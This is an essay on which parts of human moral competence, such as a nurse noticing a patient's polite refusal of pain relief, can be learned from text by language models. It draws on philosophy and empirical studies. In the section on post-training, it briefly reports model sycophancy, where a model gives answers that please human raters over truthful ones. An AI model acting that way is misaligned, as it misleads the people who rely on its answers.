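# Which parts of human moral competence are absent from written text

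## What is moral competence, and what would it mean for text to lack part of it?

Moral competence is the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, weigh it, judge and act, and to do so because of the considerations that matter. Philosophers have long asked how much of that ability can be put into words. Some of what decent people do looks like following rules that anyone could write down, but some of it looks more like a skill that people learn by practice and struggle to explain. The question now has practical importance because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know about morality from text. If part of moral competence never gets into text, an LLM might lack that part however much text its developers collect.

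### A patient who says "don't trouble yourself"

An elderly woman is in hospital the day after surgery, and a nurse offers her something for the pain. "Don't trouble yourself," she says. A poor or rushed nurse would take this as a no and move on, but a good nurse sees that she may not mean it. He asks again in a different way, and she turns out to be in a good deal of pain and to have said no because she didn't want to be a nuisance.

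In *Barriers and practices in pain management for intubated patients*, a survey of critical care nurses in the southern West Bank, 105 of 199 agreed that patients' reluctance to bother nurses gets in the way of treating pain.

In that half-minute at the bedside, the nurse first has to notice how stiffly the patient lies, or that she glances at the busy corridor before she answers. Nursing researchers call this moral sensitivity, and the review *Moral sensitivity of nursing students* describes it partly as an immediate, intuitive perception that a patient is vulnerable. Then he has to weigh her pain against her right to refuse, and her refusal may be sincere. Nurses interviewed for *Barriers and facilitators to effective pain management in elderly Arab patients* described patients who see suffering as a way to earn God's favour and turn down medication even when they are obviously in pain.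 A woman who refuses for that reason and a woman who refuses out of politeness may use nearly the same words, but the nurse owes them different things, so he has to judge which reason is hers and what to do. He has to act on that judgment while other patients wait, in a tone that makes it easy for her to say yes. If he gets it wrong and presses a woman who meant no, he has to repair the damage by noticing that she is annoyed, apologising, and remembering it the next day.

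*Moral sensitivity and its dimensions in Iranian nursing students* uses a well-known alternative division of ethical decision-making into moral sensitivity, judgment, motivation and character. Unfortunately, it has no separate place for repair, even though a nurse learns a good deal about a particular patient from misunderstanding her.

### Competence and performance

Suppose the ward's checklist requires staff to ask everyone twice. A nurse who follows it will do right by this patient without noticing anything about her, but he will also badger the patient who meant no the first time.

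Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* in 2026 for testing AI systems around this difference. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news outlet of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they define moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a co-author who teaches philosophy at the university, gives lying as an example. A competent judge would consider whether a lie to one's spouse is part of planning a surprise party, but not whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday, because the day is morally irrelevant.

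*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains that Haas and colleagues start from Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. We usually explain people's good performance by their competence, but that inference is shaky for an LLM because the model may be reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. Freire and colleagues also distinguish competence from moral agency (acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility) and from moral status (being something that others can wrong). A system might handle moral considerations well without being blameworthy for its mistakes or capable of being harmed.

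Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence differently, as "the ability to act in accordance with moral principles". Read literally, that definition counts the checklist nurse as morally competent, at least when the checklist gives the right answer. In practice the two groups' views are closer than their definitions suggest. Kilov and colleagues test whether a model can identify the relevant features of a case, weight them, attach reasons to them, reach an overall judgment and recognise what information is missing. They also insist that moral reasoning differs from predicting people's verdicts, much as doing arithmetic differs from predicting people's answers, since a perfect predictor would reproduce their mistakes.

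The word "principles" matters more. Principles are the kind of thing one can write down, so defining competence by them partly answers whether text can contain it. Defining it by considerations leaves open that the nurse is responding to something he couldn't name. An overlapping team has since moved toward the second definition. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) describes competence as identifying the morally relevant features of a situation and reasoning from them to a sensible conclusion.

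Other definitions are also in use. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* equates competence with deliberating consistently in terms of the stages of moral development described by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, try to define competence without a moral standard or human baseline. They ask whether a system's choices stay the same when only the wording changes, whether they shift in one direction as the stakes rise, whether they are better than coin-flips, and whether the system avoids an option when everyone involved prefers another. Nine leading models did badly. Rewording alone changed how often a model chose an action by as much as 99 percentage points, which is a good reason not to infer competence from one correct answer. But a nurse who took every refusal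 at face value would do well on most of these measures, and Libert and colleagues acknowledge this limitation by calling their conditions a floor.

*Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from MINT Lab, a research group on AI and ethics, traces some of the conflicting verdicts on models to this variety of definitions. Haas and colleagues' definition is the hardest to test but the most useful for asking what text can convey, because it requires more than correct answers. Only under such a definition could a model answer correctly and still lack part of moral competence.

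### Three meanings of "absent from text"

What a good nurse knows is written down, at least as general fact. The Victorian Department of Health's *Pain in older people*, guidance for hospital staff in an Australian state, lists not wanting to be a nuisance among the reasons older patients keep quiet about pain. Staff training material in *Testing the Implementation of the PAIN-CPG-EIT*, a clinical trial protocol, gives the same reason (patients "do not want to upset their favorite nurse!") and recommends asking about pain several times a day. An LLM's training data very likely included many such passages. So if text lacks part of moral competence, the missing part is something other than general facts like these. People who say that text lacks moral knowledge can mean at least three things.

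The claim that text lacks part of moral competence may mean that some of it cannot be written. On this view, someone without the skill would misapply any list of general rules, however long, because the next patient will differ in some important way that the list doesn't cover. Philosophers call such knowledge uncodifiable. The Victorian guidance comes close to this view for patients who have trouble communicating: pain behaviours are individual, so identifying them takes clinical judgement and familiarity with the person. A set of written rules that let a novice do as well as an experienced nurse would refute the claim for that skill, but failed attempts to write such rules can only make it more plausible, since the next attempt might work. The case for it therefore rests heavily on argument.

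A more modest claim is that people could write the missing part down but seldom do. The nurse's notes for the evening probably record that he offered pain relief and that she eventually took it. They leave out the stiff shoulders and the second, gentler question, since any colleague can fill those in. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. To measure it here, they would compare how often an observer on the ward sees a nurse look past a polite refusal with how often people mention this in charts, textbooks, novels or online posts. The obvious remedy is to write more of these details down.

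Or the claim may be that the writing exists but reading it doesn't produce the ability, in which case more writing of the same kind would not help. A student can memorise the Victorian page and still walk away from the bed when a patient refuses. Testing this claim requires comparing learners, for instance students who only read with students who also practise on a ward. A model that gives the guidance correctly when asked but treats a refusal as final in a live case would also be some evidence.

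These claims differ in scope. The claim that something cannot be written is about every text that could ever exist, while the claim that people seldom write it is about the texts that do exist. The claim that reading does not teach it is mostly about readers, and it could be true of people and false of machines, or the other way round.

### How a language model learns

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers gather a very large body of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that came next would get a higher probability. After this process is repeated over trillions of tokens, the model can continue text very well.

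Training a model to predict text can teach it to use morally relevant details, even though the procedure isn't designed to teach ethics. In a story, a patient might say "Don't trouble yourself" and grip the bed rail. A model that treats her words as an ordinary refusal will predict the next paragraph badly, so training adjusts its parameters to make use of the grip.

Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it on examples of good answers (instruction tuning), then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a second model learns their preferences, and developers train the LLM to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, credit pretraining, instruction tuning and RLHF together with having made "at least a certain kind and degree of moral reasoning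 a solved problem".

Training on human feedback complicates any claim about what text lacks. Raters don't have to explain why they prefer one answer to another, so a model can be influenced by judgments they could never put into words. But they are judging a paragraph on a screen, with no patient in the room, and they like to hear agreement. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes the resulting sycophancy, in which models produce answers that appeal to human evaluators over truthful ones. A model with this tendency seems poorly suited to doubting a polite refusal.

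A vision-language model (VLM) adds a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers of the same form as those the language model uses for tokens. Developers train the combination on pictures paired with text. In principle, such a model can detect a grimace that nobody has described. But much of the paired text consists of captions, and if a caption writer didn't think the grimace worth mentioning, training does little to teach the model to detect it.

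### What nobody states, a learner may still infer

Pretraining also creates a fourth possibility, that a body of text never states something but contains enough hints for a learner to work it out.

The clearest demonstration is about geography rather than morality. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 further on the distances and directions between known cities and several identified only by labels such as "City 50337", with about 5,000 examples for each hidden city. No document identified City 50337 as Paris, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single example was enough to identify it. Afterwards the model could often name the city and answer questions about its country and food, without any of the distances in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to infer something complicated,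 and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks where the two were compared.

Something similar may hold for the patient. Perhaps nobody has ever written down exactly when a refusal is only politeness, but many stories contain a refusal and what happened next. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) offers similar evidence. GPT-4.5 came closer than every human participant to the average human judgment of what was socially appropriate in 555 everyday scenarios. Closeness to an average does favour whoever has the fewest personal quirks, the scenarios were already described in words, and all the models tested made similar systematic errors. Even so, it is hard to believe that anyone had written out the norm for each of the 555 scenarios. Counting explicit statements in a collection of text will therefore overstate what is missing from it.

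### A gap in the text or a failure of the learner

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a model's failure that the text lacked something. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, studied models that could correctly answer who Y's closest friend was and when that friend, asked about by name, was born, but not when Y's closest friend was born. The models failed even with 97% accuracy on the single facts. Extra training text that combined facts about a person helped with new questions about that person, but not with questions about people who appeared in no such text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports the same weakness when all the facts are in the prompt. Its test had seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. Only the largest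 training runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, showed any sign of the ability, and even there no model reliably beat guessing. Both tests required an immediate answer, and a model that first writes out its steps has a way around the problem. Still, a model might have learned that older patients understate pain, and have a patient's age and surgery in its prompt, but fail to combine them.

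This is slightly at odds with the Paris result. The most likely explanation is the amount of evidence, since thousands of documents gave clues to one hidden city, while the birthday questions depended on a single link between two facts. If so, models should absorb unstated moral patterns that are reflected throughout the text, but have more trouble combining the particular facts that matter for one patient.

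The closest test to the patient's case concerns *taarof*, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they expect others to decline and decline things they want. A taxi driver says "Be my guest this time", and the passenger is supposed to insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models released in 2024 on such scenarios. In English, none got more than 42% right where taarof was called for. Native speakers got 81.8%, and people with no Iranian background got 42.3%. Taarof looks like a clear example of something that text leaves out, especially since Persian speakers learn it through years of immersion and social feedback, without formal instruction, as the paper points out.

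Every model scored higher when asked the same questions in Persian, by 11 to 33 percentage points. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, above the 60.0% of heritage speakers, though the human participants answered only 30 scenarios and did so under the English conditions. The models already had much of the knowledge but didn't use it when asked in English.

Models sometimes score poorly because of a flaw in the test. Zhu and Lazar re-examined a benchmark that scores models' moral analyses against lists of considerations drawn up by philosophers. Three leading models had scored between 68% and 72% on a sample of 100 cases. When Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to draw up lists themselves, as the philosophers had, the lists covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included. Four small models improved even more, from under 60% to over 80%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original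 test failed to elicit what the models could do. That seems right about the models' knowledge, but the result is weaker evidence that they would notice moral considerations without being asked to list them, as a nurse at a bedside must.

One way to tell these explanations apart is to hold the training text fixed and change something else, such as the language of the question or the form of the answer. If the failure disappears, missing text did not cause it. Testing a newer model is less decisive, because newer models tend to differ in their post-training as well, and any improvement may have come from raters. A failure that persists through all such changes would be decent evidence of a gap in the existing text, but it would not show whether anyone could fill that gap by writing.

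## Can moral knowledge be fully put into words?

Philosophers have given several arguments that a good nurse's knowledge can't be put into words. Many of these arguments are good, but they don't all support the same conclusion. Some show only that nobody becomes a good nurse by memorising rules, which leaves open whether a learner could get the knowledge from text in some other way.

### Ryle's chess player

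In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argues against the view that acting intelligently means first consulting some truth and then applying it. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The stupid player memorises them all but may still play badly, because he doesn't see when a maxim applies or can't work out how to follow it.

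Ryle's regress argument is meant to rule out the answer that the player lacks one more truth, about when to use which maxim. Suppose that every intelligent act requires a prior act of considering the relevant truth. People can consider truths well or badly, since they can think of the wrong maxim, or of the right one too late. So considering a truth would require an earlier act of considering, which would require another, and nobody would ever move a piece. People do move pieces intelligently, so some intelligent acts need no such preparation. Ryle takes a similar case from Lewis Carroll. A pupil accepts the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows, so his teacher adds the premise that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts that too but still can't see that the conclusion follows.

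Ryle applies this to ethics. People show that they know how to behave by behaving well, as cooks show that they know how to cook by producing good food. Someone can behave well and still be hopeless at giving advice. Ryle calls moral rules "banisters for toddlers", meaning that they are for people who are still learning.

Ryle grants that one can always, in principle, state why a skilled person tends to succeed, though he also writes that experts can only show what they know. He mainly argues that knowing such an explanation is different from having the skill. This supports the claim that reading about a skill doesn't produce it, but gives little support to the claim that nobody could write the skill down.

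Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing-how is a kind of knowing-that. On their account, knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing that a particular way of riding is a way for you to ride, and grasping this fact in a practical manner. This doesn't require a preliminary act of thinking, so Ryle's regress argument doesn't obviously apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* partly supports them by pointing out that Ryle was attacking the idea that intelligence requires special internal acts, and that his argument doesn't automatically apply to the idea that intelligence consists in a mental state of grasping truths.

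The dispute matters less here because both sides can accept that reading is not enough for a human learner. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the nurse knows a fact, namely that asking again in this way is a way to find out whether the patient meant no. But a student who reads that sentence doesn't gain the nurse's practical grasp of the fact.

### Knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, put more weight on what people can't say. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a friend's face from thousands of others but usually can't say how. Polanyi argued that in skilled perception we rely on the details while attending to the whole they make up. The nurse attends to a patient in pain, relying on the patient's stiff shoulders and glance at the corridor without attending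 to either separately. Attending to the details can spoil the skill, as when a pianist starts to watch her own fingers and stumbles.

If Polanyi is right, we should expect experts to give thin accounts of what they do, because they are describing things they weren't attending to. Someone else might still work out what those things are. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi gives a formula for staying upright on a bicycle, in which the rider steers into the fall along a curve whose sharpness depends on the angle of the lean and the square of the speed. The knowledge is therefore available in writing, but a child learning to ride can't use it.

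*Mind over Machine* (1986), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, divides the development of such skills into five stages, using driving as one example. A novice follows rules that ignore context, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also uses cues that nobody has defined for him, like the sound of the engine. A competent driver has too many cues to handle, so he picks a goal and attends to what bears on it. A proficient driver sees immediately that he is going too fast for a wet bend but still has to decide what to do, whereas an expert takes his foot off the accelerator without deliberating.

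The Dreyfuses later argued that people mature ethically in the same way. If so, asking an expert for her rules is a poor way to capture her skill, because she will mostly give the rules she started with. This was their case against expert systems, which engineers in the 1980s built by interviewing specialists and writing down their rules. But the analogy between driving and ethics has a weakness, because a driver who misjudges bends soon finds out, while a nurse who always takes politeness for refusal may never find out. With time, he will still become as quick and confident as a good nurse.

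### What a kind person sees

Much of this goes back to Aristotle, who remarks in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people can excel at geometry but don't seem to have practical wisdom, since it concerns particular situations and takes experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests that he might reasonably be called the forefather of particularism, because he held that moral generalisations are true only for the most part. Particularism is roughly the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles.

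McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) builds the best-known modern argument on this idea. It begins with a kind person, who reliably behaves kindly when the situation calls for it, and does so because it calls for it. She must therefore be aware of what the situation requires, and McDowell describes this awareness as a sort of perception. She has to perceive more than other people's feelings, because one person's rights sometimes matter more than another person's being upset. Someone who couldn't tell when this was so would often do wrong out of gentleness. So kindness involves fairness, and by the same reasoning it also involves the other virtues. McDowell concludes that virtue is a single, complicated sensitivity to what situations require.

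McDowell thinks it quite implausible that anyone could write down what this sensitivity detects as principles from which a person who knew the facts could deduce what to do. He argues that however subtle the code, there will be cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong to its own author, and not necessarily because she has changed her mind.

McDowell argues that someone can act consistently, and therefore rationally, without following a principle. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who has been adding 2 correctly reaches 1000 and continues with 1004, 1008. Everything the pupil did before was compatible with continuing like this. We are confident that normal pupils won't, but our confidence rests on a shared human sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. People rely on that shared sense even in arithmetic, where they have a formula, so relying on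 it in ethics is not a special defect.

This is a good answer to the objection, but it doesn't establish that morality can't be codified. To show that, McDowell relies on the reader agreeing that any code would eventually go wrong. Most people who have tried to write one would probably agree, but an optimist could say we should keep trying.

In place of a code, McDowell describes a sense of which fact matters most. When a virtuous person knows that a friend is in trouble and that there is a pleasant party tonight, the trouble stands out and the party stops being a reason at all, rather than being a reason that is outweighed. McDowell warns that selfish fantasy can distort this perception, and refers his readers to Iris Murdoch, who treated morality as largely a matter of attention. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Murdoch describes a mother-in-law who behaves perfectly towards her son's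 wife but privately thinks her vulgar and noisy. She suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, makes an effort to look again, and gradually comes to see the younger woman as spontaneous and refreshingly simple. She has made moral progress without changing her outward behaviour or applying a new rule.

Lawrence Blum's *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1994) gives an example. Two people are sitting on an underground train while a woman stands near them with heavy shopping bags. Both can see her, but only one notices that she is uncomfortable. The other may have an excellent principle about helping people in discomfort, but won't apply it to her without noticing her discomfort.

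Murdoch, who was also a novelist, conveys the mother-in-law's change of heart in about a page of prose. This is consistent with McDowell's view that a skilful description can bring someone to see a case differently. He thinks we teach morality by giving a few examples, saying something about each, and expecting the learner to continue in the same spirit. But he claims that no formula can replace the learner's own grasp of how to continue. Blum's case shows one limit of written examples, because once he has written that the woman is uncomfortable, his readers no longer need to notice it themselves.

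### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the leading contemporary particularist, gives a more specific reason to doubt that a moral code is possible. According to his holism about reasons, a feature that counts in favour of one act may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (Jackson, 2016) recounts Dancy's example of a borrowed book. The fact that you borrowed it is normally a reason to return it, but not if you learn that it was stolen. Similarly, people's enjoyment of an event usually counts in its favour, but a crowd's enjoyment of a public hanging makes the hanging worse.

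Dancy supports this by comparing reasons for action with reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is ordinarily a reason to think it is red. But if you believe you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to think it is blue. Dancy sees no reason why reasons for action should be more rigid.

Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, replies that Dancy has left out part of the reason in each case. The full reason for believing that something is red is that it looks red and conditions are normal. Likewise, the feature that always counts in an act's favour is pleasure that isn't sadistic, and the principle about promises should cover only promises to do something permissible, given without coercion or deception. Other principles need no such qualifications. If stealing someone's change is the only way to phone for an ambulance, you should steal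 it, but the fact that it is stealing still counts against the act. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge add in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that holism is compatible with principles anyway. "Pleasure is a reason for an act unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering" is a principle, and it allows pleasure to count in favour of some acts but not others.

This is an adequate reply to the argument from holism, but it doesn't yield a code that an unskilled person could apply. Hooker's improved principles contain terms such as "permissible" and "coercion", which take moral skill to apply. McDowell predicted in a footnote that any universal formula would use terms that raise hard cases of their own. Hooker does state one principle in plainer language: if an act would kill a self-conscious, non-threatening human being against their will, that always counts against it. But he also agrees with the philosopher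 W. D. Ross that principles have no fixed order of priority, so people need judgment to settle conflicts between them.

The nurse can therefore accept that relieving pain always counts in favour of an act and that overriding a refusal always counts against it. He still has to decide which matters more tonight, and whether "Don't trouble yourself" was a refusal. Sandis (2021) takes a sensible middle position in *Virtue Ethics and Particularism*, arguing that morality can't be reduced to a code that sorts actions into forbidden, obligatory and permissible, but that this doesn't mean general principles play no part in shaping it.

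### The pattern dilemma

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raise a harder problem for particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They start with how our moral verdicts depend on ordinary facts. Suppose we hear that someone broke a promise, and we judge that she acted wrongly. If we then learn that she had to break it to save a life, we decide that she was right. If we later learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first verdict.

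People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to cases they have never met. If right acts had nothing in common that could in principle be described without moral terms, however long the description, the examples would give a learner no guide to the next case, and nobody could have learned the word. If right acts do have something like this in common, then strong particularism, which denies that there is any such pattern, is false.

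Dancy answered this kind of charge in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He accepts that we might acquire moral concepts from examples, but denies that the similarities between the examples must be ones that only a believer in principles can recognise. McDowell's discussion suggests one way this could work. Kind acts may resemble each other in a way that only someone with roughly human concerns can see, and look like a jumble to anyone else. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of moral concepts. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, defends it against Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that factors that are not specifically evaluative can explain it.

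If Väyrynen is right, moral words may be no harder to learn from examples than many other words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* points out that philosophers have spent their lives looking for exceptionless definitions of knowledge, truth and probability without finding any that are widely accepted. Ordinary people and LLMs still use these words well enough.

To argue from particularism that text can't teach morality, one has to claim that moral judgments follow a pattern only creatures like us can pick up. If there were no pattern at all, it would be a mystery how children learn. But if other kinds of learner could pick up the pattern, one with enough examples might do so even though nobody can state it.

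### From "no rulebook" to "not in text"

Text contains some moral rules and many more cases. Novels, court judgments, advice columns and family quarrels on internet forums describe what someone did and what other people thought of it. Ryle and McDowell argue that a person couldn't acquire moral skill by learning a code, but an LLM doesn't learn from text in that way. Ryle thought that people acquire skills through exercises, helped by criticism, examples and precepts. Pretraining, with its constant corrections, is more like an exercise than like memorising maxims, although the model practises predicting text rather than looking after patients.

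Grammar is the best precedent for learning tacit knowledge from text. It is a clear case of tacit knowledge, since native speakers follow many grammatical rules that they can't state. Yet *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) reports fairly robust evidence that LLMs learn and represent grammatical rules. So a machine may be able to learn something from people's writing even if they can't state it. Grammar is a favorable case, however, because every sentence that anyone writes is an example of it, and far fewer are examples of good moral judgment.

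Dancy has suggested that neural networks might help to explain how people learn to tell right from wrong without principles. In *Rules*, the philosopher Paul Churchland illustrates this idea with a toy network that recognises emotions in faces. Its 4,096 input units feed 80 further units, which feed five output cells, one for each emotion. Training adjusts the connections between units until a happy face activates the cell for happiness, without anyone writing a rule about mouths or eyebrows. Churchland thinks that moral skill works like this on a vast scale, with the brain matching each new situation to prototypes built up from experience. On this view, a child who sees a classmate's hand in someone else's lunch bag sees a theft straight away.

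Churchland's evidence includes a relative, Aunt Betty, who lost all use of language after a stroke but still comforted upset children and shared out pastries fairly. Her case is striking evidence against the view that people consult rules as they act. But she had spent a lifetime talking before the stroke, so her case shows little about whether she could have learned to behave this way without language.

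When Churchland and the Dreyfuses attacked rules, they were partly attacking computer programs that work by applying them. LLMs are neural networks, so that part of the attack doesn't apply to them in any simple way. Weinberger (2024) similarly observes in *The Rise of Particulars* that machine learning generalises very powerfully from particular cases but doesn't produce anything like an ethical principle.

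Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, trained simple networks to classify moral cases and doubts that the networks support Dancy's particularism. Guarini relies on the idea of a "surveyable standard", one of limited length and complexity. The limit matters because an LLM's parameters are a finite list of numbers, and a person with no moral sense could in theory do the arithmetic by hand. If an LLM judged well, moral judgment would in a sense have been written down. But no human could read it or learn from it in that form, and McDowell was surely thinking of codes that people could use.

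The more serious worry comes from Wittgenstein's example of a pupil learning to continue a number series. Any finite set of cases can be continued in many ways, and McDowell thinks that human learners continue in the same way because they share a nature and a form of life. Hubert Dreyfus raised the same problem for neural networks in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), arguing that a network would need a body like ours, and our needs, desires and emotions, to generalise as we do. An LLM might therefore agree with us about every familiar case and then diverge in an unfamiliar one. More examples make this less likely but can't rule it out. The philosophical arguments don't settle how often this happens, so it has to be tested by experiment.

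### Can a language model have tacit knowledge?

Budding asks whether what an LLM learns deserves to be called tacit knowledge, using criteria from the philosopher Martin Davies. Davies wanted a middle category between a system that contains an explicit rule and one whose behaviour merely happens to fit the rule. He set three conditions:

- The system's inputs and outputs must mean something.
- Inputs with a common meaning must pass through a common mechanism. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" should both lead to "Paris" by the same internal route, and not as two separately memorised sentences.
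- Those inputs must share some property that sets the mechanism going.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the last condition because they represent the same word slightly differently in each context. Budding relaxes the condition to require only that inputs with similar meanings have similar representations inside the model. As evidence for the common mechanism, Budding relies on an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited the parameters of GPT-J, an early LLM. Such an edit alters one part of the network so that, for example, the model associates the Eiffel Tower with Rome. The changes mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts intact, as one would expect if a single mechanism handled each fact.

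Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over or affected other facts. Hase and colleagues later found that editing elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not reveal where a model stores a fact.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about moral knowledge, because "tacit" here describes how the model stores something, and the location of the Eiffel Tower is easy to put into words. The experiment makes it plausible that LLMs hold more than a list of memorised sentences, but it doesn't show that they have learned things people can't say. A moral version might look for whatever inside a model responds to a patient's fear of being a nuisance, alter it, and check whether the model's judgments change in every case of polite refusal and in no others.

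### Three reasons why knowledge stays tacit

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge by why each stays tacit. Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of relations between people, who may keep it secret, assume that everyone knows it, or not realise that a newcomer needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on how human bodies and brains work. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle, which a rider can't do by following a formula, though an engineer could build a machine that does. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Cycling in traffic, for example, requires an understanding of what other road users expect, which varies between cities and changes over time. Collins thinks that people acquire such knowledge only by taking part in the society, and that nobody knows how to build a machine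 that could do the same.

The nurse's skill includes all three. He knows that this patient always says no the first time, which is relational knowledge that his colleagues could quickly add to her notes. His softer voice and well-timed pause are somatic, and perhaps so is the discomfort he feels when he sees her wince. Knowing how often he may ask before concern turns into badgering is collective, since it depends on what people in that place and generation take an offer and a refusal to mean. Weighing her pain against her wishes is harder to classify. Much of it looks collective, because a society largely settles what respecting a refusal involves, but if McDowell is right, it is more a way of seeing all the rest than a further piece of knowledge.

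Collins's idea of interactional expertise complicates his pessimism about machines. Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a practice, gained by talking with practitioners without ever doing what they do. Collins, a sociologist, tested himself by answering technical questions about gravitational waves alongside a physicist, and most of the physicists who judged the answers couldn't tell which were his. So talk can teach someone a great deal about a practice they couldn't carry out. An LLM that discusses bedside manner sensitively may have this kind of expertise.

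However, Collins acquired his fluency through years of conversation, while LLMs have mostly had to read. In *Large language models and scientific discourse*, Collins and Thorne discuss how physicists decided to ignore a fringe paper in their field, relying largely on tacit knowledge built up through mostly spoken conversation within closed groups of experts. Collins and Thorne argue that LLMs cannot access such conversation, or at least do not currently.

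Everyday morality is less closed than gravitational-wave physics, because people argue in public, and at length, about whether a guest was rude or a friend should have insisted. The taarof experiments suggest that writing does convey some collective knowledge, since the models handled Persian ritual politeness much better when asked in Persian. LLMs are probably weakest on the understandings that small groups, such as a family or the night staff of one ward, have settled among themselves and had no reason to write down.

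## Do people follow moral principles they cannot state?

If Polanyi was right that skilled people rely on details they aren't attending to, we would expect ordinary people to often judge by principles they can't name. Psychologists can test this by giving people two cases that differ in one respect, checking whether their judgments differ, and then asking them why.

### Evan, Dennis and the falling man

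Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three principles in this way. The first is that harm caused by action is worse than the same harm caused by doing nothing. The second is that harm intended as the means to a goal is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. The third is that harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it. They use "principle" to mean only a factor that consistently changes people's judgments, however the mind produces the change.

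In one of the pairs about means, a runaway boxcar is heading towards five people. Evan can pull a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of the boxcar, and the man's body will slow it and save the five. Dennis can save the five by pulling a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track, but the same lever drops a man off a footbridge onto that track, where the boxcar will hit him. If the falling man landed clear of the rails, Dennis's plan would still work, but Evan's would fail because he needs the boxcar to hit the man.

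Evan also appears in two more pairs. The pair about action includes Jeff, who chooses not to pull a lever that would stop the man from falling, and the pair about contact includes Frank, who pushes the man off with his hands.

The 332 participants rated each act on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). On average, they rated Dennis's act half a point above Evan's, Jeff's 0.7 points above Evan's, and Evan's about one point above Frank's. The study tested each principle on six pairs with different stories. The average difference was in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs and statistically significant in 17.

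Participants then looked again at up to five pairs of cases they had judged in line with a principle, and explained their judgments. Cushman and colleagues scored these explanations generously, counting any factual difference between the two cases as sufficient if it could account for the judgments, even if it wasn't the principle under test. The percentages below are shares of the 526 explanations, not of people.

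| Principle | Sufficient explanation | Unsure how to explain | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action worse than omission | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Means worse than side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |
| Contact worse than no contact | 60% | 4% | 13% |

People could usually state the principle about action, but usually couldn't state the one about means. They could often state the principle about contact, but some then rejected it. One participant admitted being "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing".

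Chance might explain some of this. Half a point is small compared with how much the answers varied, so some participants probably rated Evan below Dennis by chance and had no reason to give when asked. But several of the contact pairs produced differences just as small, and people explained those pairs nearly twice as often. The result also held when Cushman and colleagues adjusted for the size of the differences.

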